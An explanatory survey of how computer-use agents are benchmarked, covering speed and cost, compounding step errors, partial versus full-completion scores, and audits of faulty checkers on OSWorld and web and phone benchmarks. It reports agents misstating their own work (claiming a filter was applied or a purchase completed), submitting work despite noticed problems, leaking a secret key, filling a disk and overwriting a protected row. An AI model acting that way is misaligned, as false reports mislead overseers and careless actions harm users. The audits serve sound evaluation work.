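Agents are much faster than they were in 2025. Aggarwal and colleagues built cua-speedrun, which runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and records its score, time and cost. Timing starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when the agent finishes, so it excludes set-up and checking.

To keep the tests affordable, the researchers used only 50 OSWorld tasks. They first removed tasks that depend on the internet, which left 295. They then looked for a small subset on which nine models showed the same pattern of successes and failures as on all 295. To test the method, they repeated the selection without one model and used the resulting subset to predict that model's score on all 295. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but more than 4 points with 49 or 51. Small score differences on the 50 tasks are therefore weak evidence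 that one model is better than another.

They tested 56 combinations of model, settings and harness, including these:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 seconds | $0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
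| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 seconds | $0.64 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 seconds | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 seconds | $0.01 |

Models with the same score can differ greatly in speed and cost. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, took 4.4 times as long as GPT-6 Astra at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the best score for less than a sixth of what Astra cost at its highest setting.

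The best agents now work at roughly the pace of the students, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. The comparison is approximate because the students attempted all 369 tasks and because a median gives less weight to very slow attempts than an average does.

The scores in this table aren't comparable with the official list. Claude Opus 5, for example, has 91.6% in this table but 83.4% on the official list. Aggarwal and colleagues used fewer tasks, left out those that need the internet, and fixed errors in the tools that pass on clicks and keystrokes. The scores also include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90.8% but fully completed only 87.2% of the tasks.

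Models from three companies share the top score of 91.6%, which suggests that there is little room left for higher scores. In five runs at low effort on the same 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42 tasks every time and never fully completed six, so more attempts would hardly have raised its score. Those six tasks may be too hard for the model, or their checkers may be rejecting correct work, and the score doesn't show which.

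Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, was slower when it reasoned less. At low effort it averaged 492 seconds and scored 33.6%, while at medium effort it averaged 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. It wrote less at each step but needed far more steps, because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. With newer models, extra reasoning sometimes only added time. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but took twice as long at medium.

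Grouping actions saved time, as Abhyankar and colleagues had expected. GPT-6 Astra usually issues several actions at once. When the researchers limited it to one action per response, at its highest reasoning effort, it still scored 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Even with grouping, the model can complete the same task in very different ways. On a task to clean up a column of film titles, one successful attempt entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds. Another selected the whole column, filled it with a single formula and finished in 40 seconds.

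Speeding up the computer made GPT-6 Astra slower at low effort. A standard harness takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, mostly because it waits by design. With a version the researchers built that takes less than a thirtieth of a second, the model's average time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. In one attempt, it opened the "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It had to take another screenshot, which arrived almost six seconds later and showed the window open.

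## Why long tasks in a changing environment are harder to pass and to score

GPT-6 Astra took its "Save As" screenshot too early but recovered within seconds. A long task has hundreds of chances for a mistake like this, and later work may depend on the step that went wrong.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where an attempt takes about 30 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks released in June 2026, the same model completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result at launch.

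### How small errors add up

The formula for combined MiniWoB tasks, *p*ⁿ, also applies to the steps of a single task, where *p* is the chance of getting a step right and *n* is the number of steps. It assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps in the task | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 30 | 74% |
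| 99% | 318 | 4% |
| 99.8% | 318 | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (clicks, keystrokes, commands and so on) per task on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would look almost perfect in a step-by-step test, but it would complete only about one in 25 tasks of this length. To complete half of them, it could make no more than about one unrepaired mistake every 460 steps.

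Agents do repair some of their mistakes, which changes the figures a lot. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of its errors, it behaves like a more accurate agent that never recovers, with

*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, then *p*′ is 0.99, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Recovering from 80% of errors therefore helps as much as making 80% fewer errors.

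The AndroidWorld test in which agents took over after another agent's mistake gives a rough idea of real recovery rates. MobileRun completed 84% as many tasks after inheriting a mistake as it did from a clean start, and FinalRun completed 57% as many. If these ratios were their values of *r*, an agent with *p* = 0.95 would complete 20 steps 85% of the time with MobileRun's rate and 65% with FinalRun's. The ratios are only stand-ins for *r*, because the agents took over partway through and had less of the task left to do. The formula also ignores the steps a repair takes, which count toward the step limit.

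Real errors aren't independent, either. Some steps are much harder than others, and one misunderstanding can spoil many steps in a row, as when GTA1 kept clicking the same wrong point for 18 steps. Tasks also differ in difficulty. In its repeated OSWorld runs, GPT-6 Astra mostly failed the same six tasks, so chance explains little of its score. An agent that always completes half of a benchmark's tasks and never completes the other half will score 50% however long the tasks are.

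Even so, the formula gives a useful first estimate of the effect of length alone. Opus 4.8's 83.5% success rate over about 30 steps corresponds to a *p* of 99.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, with one action per step, it averaged 190.5 steps. The formula gives a success rate of about 32% at that length, but the model completed 18.5% of tasks. Length could therefore account for most of the fall, but the steps in OSWorld 2.0 also seem to be harder, or the mistakes harder to repair.

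### Why a model that imitates people can drift

For a model trained to copy people, one error can make the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the expected loss from these errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is on a screen that the person also visited. An error can take it to a screen that none of the demonstrations contain. It has no example to copy there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of *T* steps, an error at the first step can spoil all *T* of them, an error at the second can spoil *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

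ε*T* + ε(*T* − 1) + … + ε = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

With ε = 1%, the worst case is 2.1 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 8.2 in a 40-step task, almost four times as many. In an offline test, the expected number of mismatches would only double, from 0.2 to 0.4, because the harness returns the model to the person's screen after every step.

The result is a worst case, and many models will do better. If a model always gets back to a familiar screen within *k* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most about ε*Tk*, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. Demonstrations with the mistakes edited out don't teach a model how to recover. Reinforcement learning in a live environment can, because the model practises on the screens its own errors lead to.

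### What a live environment adds

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. Each is a complete piece of work, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Hosting the sites lets the researchers set up every account before an attempt and inspect it afterwards.

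In one task, the user asks the agent to file a reimbursement claim. The agent has to:

1. read a guide to the claims system, which explains the account codes and the rules for attachments
2. find the receipts in the user's email and match them to charges at the bank
3. look up the employee's details in an earlier claim
4. take account of a new email that arrives while it is working
5. ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence
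6. review the claim and submit it.

The agent has to find much of the information it needs during the task. The instruction omits the employee's details and the fact that an old claim contains them. Yuan and colleagues count 43 tasks that depend on such unstated information and 43, some of them the same tasks, in which the agent has to keep track of many items at once. An agent that works from screenshots has to remember this information after the window showing it has closed.

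Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. In one attempt, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, along with a file that contained a secret access key. Deleting the file wouldn't make the key safe, since someone might already have copied it. The recovery rate *r* is zero for an error like this, even if the agent notices it.

In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. One involves purchase orders that must follow certain rules. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. A decision that was right when the agent made it can later become wrong, so to pass, the agent has to keep checking the chat and review finished work.

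The screen can also change while the model is processing a screenshot. On a hotel booking site, a promotional pop-up moves continuously. The agent locates the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person can close it easily. Longer reasoning might help the agent elsewhere in the task, but here it gives the pop-up more time to move. Six tasks have a moving or changing display of this kind.

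Another six tasks require the agent to ask the user something. An AI model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts for that task, so the agent can't get the whole solution by asking for it. When a visa-related application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking the user.

### Why the score becomes less certain

AndroidWorld's text-message checker needs to find one message in one database. A checker for a two-hour task has to cover many results, each of which may have several acceptable versions. OSWorld 2.0 uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. They examine the final state and have no fixed order, so agents can do the work in different ways.

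Checkpoints can still be too loose or too strict. Yuan and colleagues describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a checker that tests only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. A checker that is too strict might reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference. To find such problems, the researchers had a coding agent write tests for each checker, two people complete each task, and several strong AI agents attempt it. They changed or removed tasks that remained ambiguous.

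Code can't judge some things, such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its recipient. For these checkpoints, an AI model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Its answers account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score on any single task.

Every extra checkpoint also adds another chance for a scoring error. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of perfect attempts would fail at least one. The average share of checkpoints passed would fall by only one percentage point.

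Unwanted side effects are even harder to score, because there is no complete list of what an agent might damage. OSWorld 2.0 checks for some of them in some tasks and reports the results separately, so an agent can get full marks for a task and still leak a key. In one audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space but downloaded 372 MB of files anyway, which filled the disk.

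Long attempts also cost more, so researchers can afford fewer of them. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at launch, roughly 100 times what GPT-6 Astra cost per task in the speed tests on shorter OSWorld tasks. One run of the full benchmark with Opus 4.8 cost $7,800. With 108 tasks, each one is worth 0.9 points, and the margin of error on a score of about 20% is nearly eight points either way. That margin is too wide to separate several of the models in the launch results.

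### Full completion or partial credit

Suppose checkpoint *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the agent passed it and 0 if it didn't. OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores for each task:

partial score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

binary score = Πᵢ *c*ᵢ

The binary score is 1 only if the agent passes every checkpoint. These launch results are the average of each score over the tasks, with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means the model could issue several actions after one screenshot.

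| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |

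The best model's partial score of 54.8% includes 20.6 points from the tasks it completed, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If its checkpoint results had instead been independent, its chance of passing 27 in a row would have been about one in eleven million.

Partial credit is better for comparing weak agents, which may complete almost nothing, and for tracking progress between versions. It also limits how much a faulty checkpoint can distort the score. But the score depends on how the designers divided the task and weighted its parts, and it doesn't show whether the result is usable. For example, a report with one section missing may still save someone several hours, but a reimbursement claim with one wrong account code may be rejected.

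Readers can easily mistake a partial score for the share of tasks completed. According to Steel.dev, Sai's 73% is a partial score, but Cross read it as the share of tasks Sai could do unattended. Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks, which suggests that a company would have to handle nearly three-quarters of such work itself.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. On *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 69.6%. Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, completed fewer tasks (33.3%) but had a higher partial score (73.1%).

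The gap between the two scores also appears outside computer use. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of legal work with a median of 56 criteria per task, Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks.

Epoch AI uses full completion as its main measure for OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it shows the differences between them more clearly. Full completion is the better measure of whether an agent can work unattended, provided the checkpoints are sound. The partial score is still worth publishing beside it, since agents that hardly start and agents that nearly finish can both have a low completion rate.

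### Where the attempts went wrong

Longer tasks had lower completion rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that people were expected to finish in under 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues compared completed more than 10% of the tasks expected to take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The 108 tasks are split across the time bands, so one more success could move a band's rate by several points.

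But even the shortest tasks usually ended in failure, so length can't fully explain the failures. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks expected to take people half an hour or less, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. These percentages fit a group of just nine tasks, so they are very uncertain. Still, the moving pop-up shows how agents can fail at a short task. An earlier study found that the time a software engineering task takes people largely predicts whether AI agents succeed at it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this holds only partly for computer use.

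A larger step budget helped less than one might expect. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives results for three budgets:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tasks completed | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, partial score | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tasks completed | 4.6% | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, partial score | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

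Raising the step limit from 300 to 500 increased Opus 4.7's partial score by 9.3 points, but the model completed only one more task. The extra steps let it do more of the work, but it still didn't get the last details right. GPT-5.5 averaged only 95 steps, so it seldom needed the higher limit.

Yuan and colleagues tagged every task with the difficulties it contains, such as conflicting information or a changing display, to find out what stopped the agents. A low score on tasks with a particular tag doesn't show that the difficulty caused the failures, because an agent may fail before reaching it. They therefore examined attempts by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3, and recorded whether each agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it. The agents were weakest at inferring unstated information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and noticing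 changes.

In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's visible interface and preserved the spreadsheet's structure, but missed an approval. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file changes and similar methods, compared with about 37% for Opus 4.7. Direct editing is fast, but the agent may not see a rule or warning that the program would display.

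Other failures came from a lack of specialist knowledge. When agents had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, they read the dimensions but produced a plausible model with the wrong geometry. In the reimbursement task, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but submitted the claim with the wrong daily allowances and attachments. Agents often kept earlier findings only in compressed form in their running reasoning, and lost details over hundreds of steps.

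Agents also did little to check and correct their work, with recovery and repair taking up less than 7% of their activity. They left most tasks unfinished, and some noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, so the low figure probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes or fixed them quickly. In terms of the earlier formula, both *p* and *r* were too low for tasks of this length.

### Results since the launch

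These failures come from models that were current in June 2026, and completion rates have roughly doubled since then. Claude Opus 5 had the best result on Snorkel AI's leaderboard on 5 December 2026, at 44.3%. Anthropic ran tests in a separate set-up, averaging five runs per model.

| Model | Tested by | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
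| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36.1% | 72.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The newer models complete more tasks and get further on the ones they don't complete. Fable 5.1's scores may be slightly low, because it got zero on any task that triggered its safety filters.

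Part of the rise since June may come from changes to the benchmark. An August release altered some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic made further corrections before its tests. Snorkel AI also lists a second result for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, in which it completed only 31.4% of tasks. That is still well above the 20.6% from the launch, so the models have almost certainly improved, but it is unclear by how much.

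They have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations of response time, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and earned a partial score of 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Both were faster than the human median of 1.6 hours, although they often left the work incomplete. OpenAI also says that Astra is better at taking in new requirements without losing the original goal, and at asking the user when an answer could change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier models were weak at both.

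For the latest models, the available scores give only partial credit. Steel.dev lists Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2% on the tasks that work without internet access, taking the best of three runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no GPT-6.2 entry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on a newer version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, again for the tasks that work offline:

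| Model | Partial score on OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

A partial score of 89.3% is compatible with very different completion rates. If Fable 5.2 averaged 62% on its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did on OSWorld 2.0, it completed about 72% of all tasks. If it averaged 80%, it completed about 47%. A company deciding how much work to leave unattended would need to know which completion rate is closer to the truth.

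## What audits found wrong with live tasks and their checkers

Several groups have checked live tasks and recorded attempts for wrong verdicts caused by faulty tasks or checkers. One review of OSWorld found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, and another found that 17.5% of a sample of attempts recorded as failures had been judged wrongly.

### Repairing OSWorld

By mid-2025, XLANG Lab had collected about 300 reports of problems with OSWorld, even though the team had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the 2024 release. About ten people spent two months verifying the reports and making repairs, which they released in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. Most of the problems fell into four categories.

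Some websites had changed, and others blocked the agent. One task relied on exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file, but the site had removed that option. Other sites showed the agent a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) or refused connections from its region. The team sent some traffic through other addresses and replaced the most heavily protected sites, such as by swapping one ticket seller for another.

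Some set-up steps ran before the application had loaded. In one task, the agent has to copy an image to the user's cursor position in a document. The set-up code opened the document in LibreOffice Writer and pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer was still loading, the key presses had no effect, and an agent that followed the instruction exactly would put the image in the wrong place. LibreOffice could take a minute to open on a new cloud machine, so the repaired code waits for it.

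Other instructions were ambiguous. One asked the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth wasn't available. The agent could reasonably report success, since Bluetooth was off, or issue FAIL, since there was nothing to switch off.

Finally, some checkers rejected valid answers. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changed the blank line between them, while formatting them separately did not, but either result was what the user wanted. In another task, the designers had marked changing the VS Code background as impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it. An extension can do it, but the checker failed agents that installed one and passed those that gave up.

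XLANG Lab says it mostly repaired checkers, and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable. Many repairs made the checkers more tolerant, for instance of small differences in colour or formatting. These checkers reject fewer correct results, but they can also accept more incorrect ones.

The reports probably missed many cases where checkers accepted bad work. They came largely from companies that build or test agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A developer who investigates why its agent failed will find checkers that reject good work, but it has little reason to investigate a pass. XLANG Lab adds that most people who find a fault don't report it, and that some change their own copy of the benchmark, so their scores aren't comparable with anyone else's.

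### Epoch AI's review of every task

After these repairs, Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks that most testers use. One reviewer classified every task, and a second gave an opinion on a random sample. The percentages below are based on how often the two agreed. A task can appear in more than one row.

| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A serious error makes the task invalid | About 10% |
| The task relies on live data from the internet | About 10% |
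| A terminal alone is enough to complete the task | About 15% |
| Commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking | A further 30% |
| The instruction has changed since the July 2025 repairs | About 10% |

The audits found checkers that reject valid results and checkers that accept bad ones. One task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Another asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. Its checker accepts any reduction, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. In a third task, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong.

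A serious error doesn't always make a task impossible to pass. If the answer key is wrong, a solver can pass by giving the same wrong answer, and a lax checker accepts almost anything. This may explain how the two graduate students who worked out solutions for Abhyankar and colleagues could pass all 369 original tasks.

Tasks that use live data can break at any time. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and the checker looks for certain elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass.

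An agent can do almost half of OSWorld with little or no clicking, even if it has only a mouse and keyboard, because it can open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python spreadsheet software this way, although its harness had no separate tool for running code. A higher OSWorld score may therefore come partly from better scripting, even for single models that work only from screenshots.

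Many other instructions were unclear but still valid. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether this clearly meant the text or the box. Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of tasks, because students passed 72% of the original benchmark. However, the 28% limits only how often ambiguity made the students fail, since they could have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks.

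Epoch AI also found that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's account of rewriting them only when necessary. Agents tested before the update took a noticeably different test from those tested after it.

### Re-judging 150 recorded failures

Qian and seven co-authors examined agents' attempts instead of the tasks. They took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and asked whether each verdict was right. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of websites that the testers run themselves, while AssistantBench sends agents to the live web. The other two were OSWorld and WorkArena, the benchmark of office tasks in business software. The labelling worked as follows:

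1. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently studied the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every attempt. They labelled it a genuine failure, valid work that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. For genuine failures, they also recorded the cause.
2. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they agreed.
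3. If the two human groups agreed, their label was final. A majority vote settled the rest.
4. For the other 46 attempts, the researchers kept the label that both models had given.

| Benchmark | Failures re-judged | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
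| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| **All** | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

One OSWorld task is broken because it requires the battery percentage, which the virtual machine doesn't have. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. WorkArena's checkers look up particular fields in particular records, so they may be less likely to mark a valid answer wrong.

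The samples are small, so Qian gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage estimated from a sample. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n*, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This formula gives a range of 10.4% to 22.0% for all 150 attempts, about 10% to 29% for OSWorld, and 0% to 14% for WorkArena. The OSWorld and WorkArena ranges overlap, so the sample doesn't prove that WorkArena's checkers are more reliable, and as many as one in seven of their failure verdicts could be wrong.

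The interval accounts for chance in which attempts were chosen, but not for labelling mistakes. On the 104 attempts that all four labellers saw, one AI model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, one human group judged 20.2% wrong, and the other two labellers both judged 13.5% wrong. Some disagreement was inevitable because these attempts include every one on which the two models disagreed, but the spread shows how much the result depends on the labeller. Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of rejected valid work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

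The 17.5% for OSWorld is a share of failures, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10%, which is a share of tasks. Faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose the checkers for 18 of the 361 tasks reject all valid work. One in eight failures would then be a wrong verdict for an agent that fails 144 tasks (a score of about 60%), compared with one in two for an agent that fails 36 (about 90%). The best official OSWorld score is 90.2%, so the number of remaining failures is about the same as the number of tasks Epoch AI found seriously faulty. These may not be the same tasks, since some errors let bad work pass and the team may have fixed others, but at this level a failed task is weak evidence that the agent couldn't do it.

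Qian's design can't find false passes, because every attempt in the sample had a failing verdict. This makes it impossible to tell from the audit whether OSWorld scores are too low or too high. If *s* is the measured success rate, *a* the share of passes that are wrong and *b* the share of failures that were really successes, then

true success rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

For OSWorld, *b* was 8 out of 57, or 14%. An agent with a measured score of 60% would gain 5.6 points from the correction for wrongful failures. But if 9.3% of its passes were also wrong, correcting those would cancel the gain. Qian acknowledges that the passes still need to be audited.

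### Checking the passes as well

An earlier study of web benchmarks did look at both kinds of verdict. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge 1,302 attempts by agents running four language models. They measured the precision and recall of the benchmarks' own checkers and of several AI judges against the experts' judgments. Precision is the share of attempts passed by a checker or AI judge that the experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of attempts the experts considered successful that the checker or AI judge passed.

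| Who gave the verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| The AI judge with the highest precision (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% |

About 16% of the checkers' passes were therefore wrong, but the checkers also missed 44% of the successes. Overall, the experts counted 1.5 times as many successes as the checkers did (precision divided by recall). The AI judge was too lenient, passing about 1.2 times as many attempts as the experts did.

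The checkers often failed an answer over its wording. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named the right park in a full sentence failed because the checker accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

The AI judges tended to accept the agent's claims about its own work. In one attempt, the agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had, and the judge accepted this. In another, the task was to buy a box of cereal. The agent found the right one but never bought it, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

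These errors didn't affect all models equally, as the WebArena success rates show:

| Model | Experts | WebArena's checkers | AI judge (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both the checkers and the AI judge put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. Even when every model faces the same faulty checker, the ranking can be unfair if the models phrase their answers differently or take different routes.

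All four models are now old, so the size of these gaps may not apply to current agents. Qian's audit doesn't independently confirm the gaps, because its 93 web attempts come from the same collection. Neither study reports how many OSWorld passes are false.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for false passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that agents do through a graphical interface and a terminal. They asked four questions about each recorded pass:

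- Does the benchmark's own checker still pass the saved work when someone runs it again?
- Did the agent work out its answer, instead of copying it or making it up?
- Did the agent make any serious false claim about what it had done?
- Does the agent get a similar result when it repeats the task?

Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, and some scored zero when the researchers reran the same checker on the saved output. These results show that scripts can give full marks to work that doesn't deserve them, which an audit of failures would miss. The other 77.4% were not necessarily wrong, because a correct pass could miss the standard if the agent failed on a repeat or the checker couldn't run offline.

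### People as judges on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people rather than scripted checkers judge agents on live websites. They began with 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded demonstrations. About two years later, 47% of these tasks were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution, so someone following the recording on the real website would often get stuck.

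The researchers made a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, by keeping or rewriting some of the tasks and adding others. It has 300 tasks on 136 websites. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

One of those four, Browser Use, had a self-reported success rate close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark that used live websites and an AI judge. It completed 30.0% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web when people judged its work. Part of the difference comes from WebVoyager's judge, which relied on the agent's final message and often accepted false statements in it as true. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method to Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web attempts, with GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed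 with people only 71.3% of the time.

Online-Mind2Web's tasks were also harder. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The full agents also had instructions not to use Google Search. The judge's errors therefore can't explain all of the 60-point drop.

Human judging is hard to repeat for every new model. Six agents on 300 tasks produced 1,800 attempts, which needed at least 3,600 human judgments. Xue and colleagues therefore built an AI judge, WebJudge, that lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, it agreed with people 85.7% of the time, and its success rates for the six agents differed from the human-judged rates by 3.8 points on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish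 Operator's success rate from Browser Use's, but not to rank the four agents that scored around 30%.

### Faults on the emulated phone

The evidence on AndroidWorld is less systematic and comes mostly from researchers who ran into problems while testing their own agents. The most detailed list is from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, who consider 13 of the 116 tasks faulty or unreasonably hard:

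| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker or the task's details are wrong | 4 | A notes app adds ".md" to a new file's name, but the checker looks for the name without it |
| An app or the emulator hangs | 3 | The VLC video player never finishes loading the files for a playlist |
| The task takes too many steps | 6 | The icons in a sports app have no text labels, so the agent has to open every activity to find its type |

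The last example is a gap in the accessibility tree. An agent that reads only the list of elements can't tell a run from a bike ride, although someone looking at the screen might recognise the icons. The fault is in the app, and a blind person using a screen reader would have the same difficulty. A benchmark can reasonably include this difficulty, but the step budget has to allow for the extra work.

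Wang and colleagues' agent scores 76.7% on all 116 tasks (89 completed) and 84.47% without the 13 on their list (87 of 103), so it must have completed two of the 13. Favreau and colleagues completed all 116 at least once in three runs with the official checkers, though with a much larger step budget. So none of the 13 seems to be impossible in every set-up. Some of the faults may appear only with certain software or seeds, and others may be complaints about the step budget.

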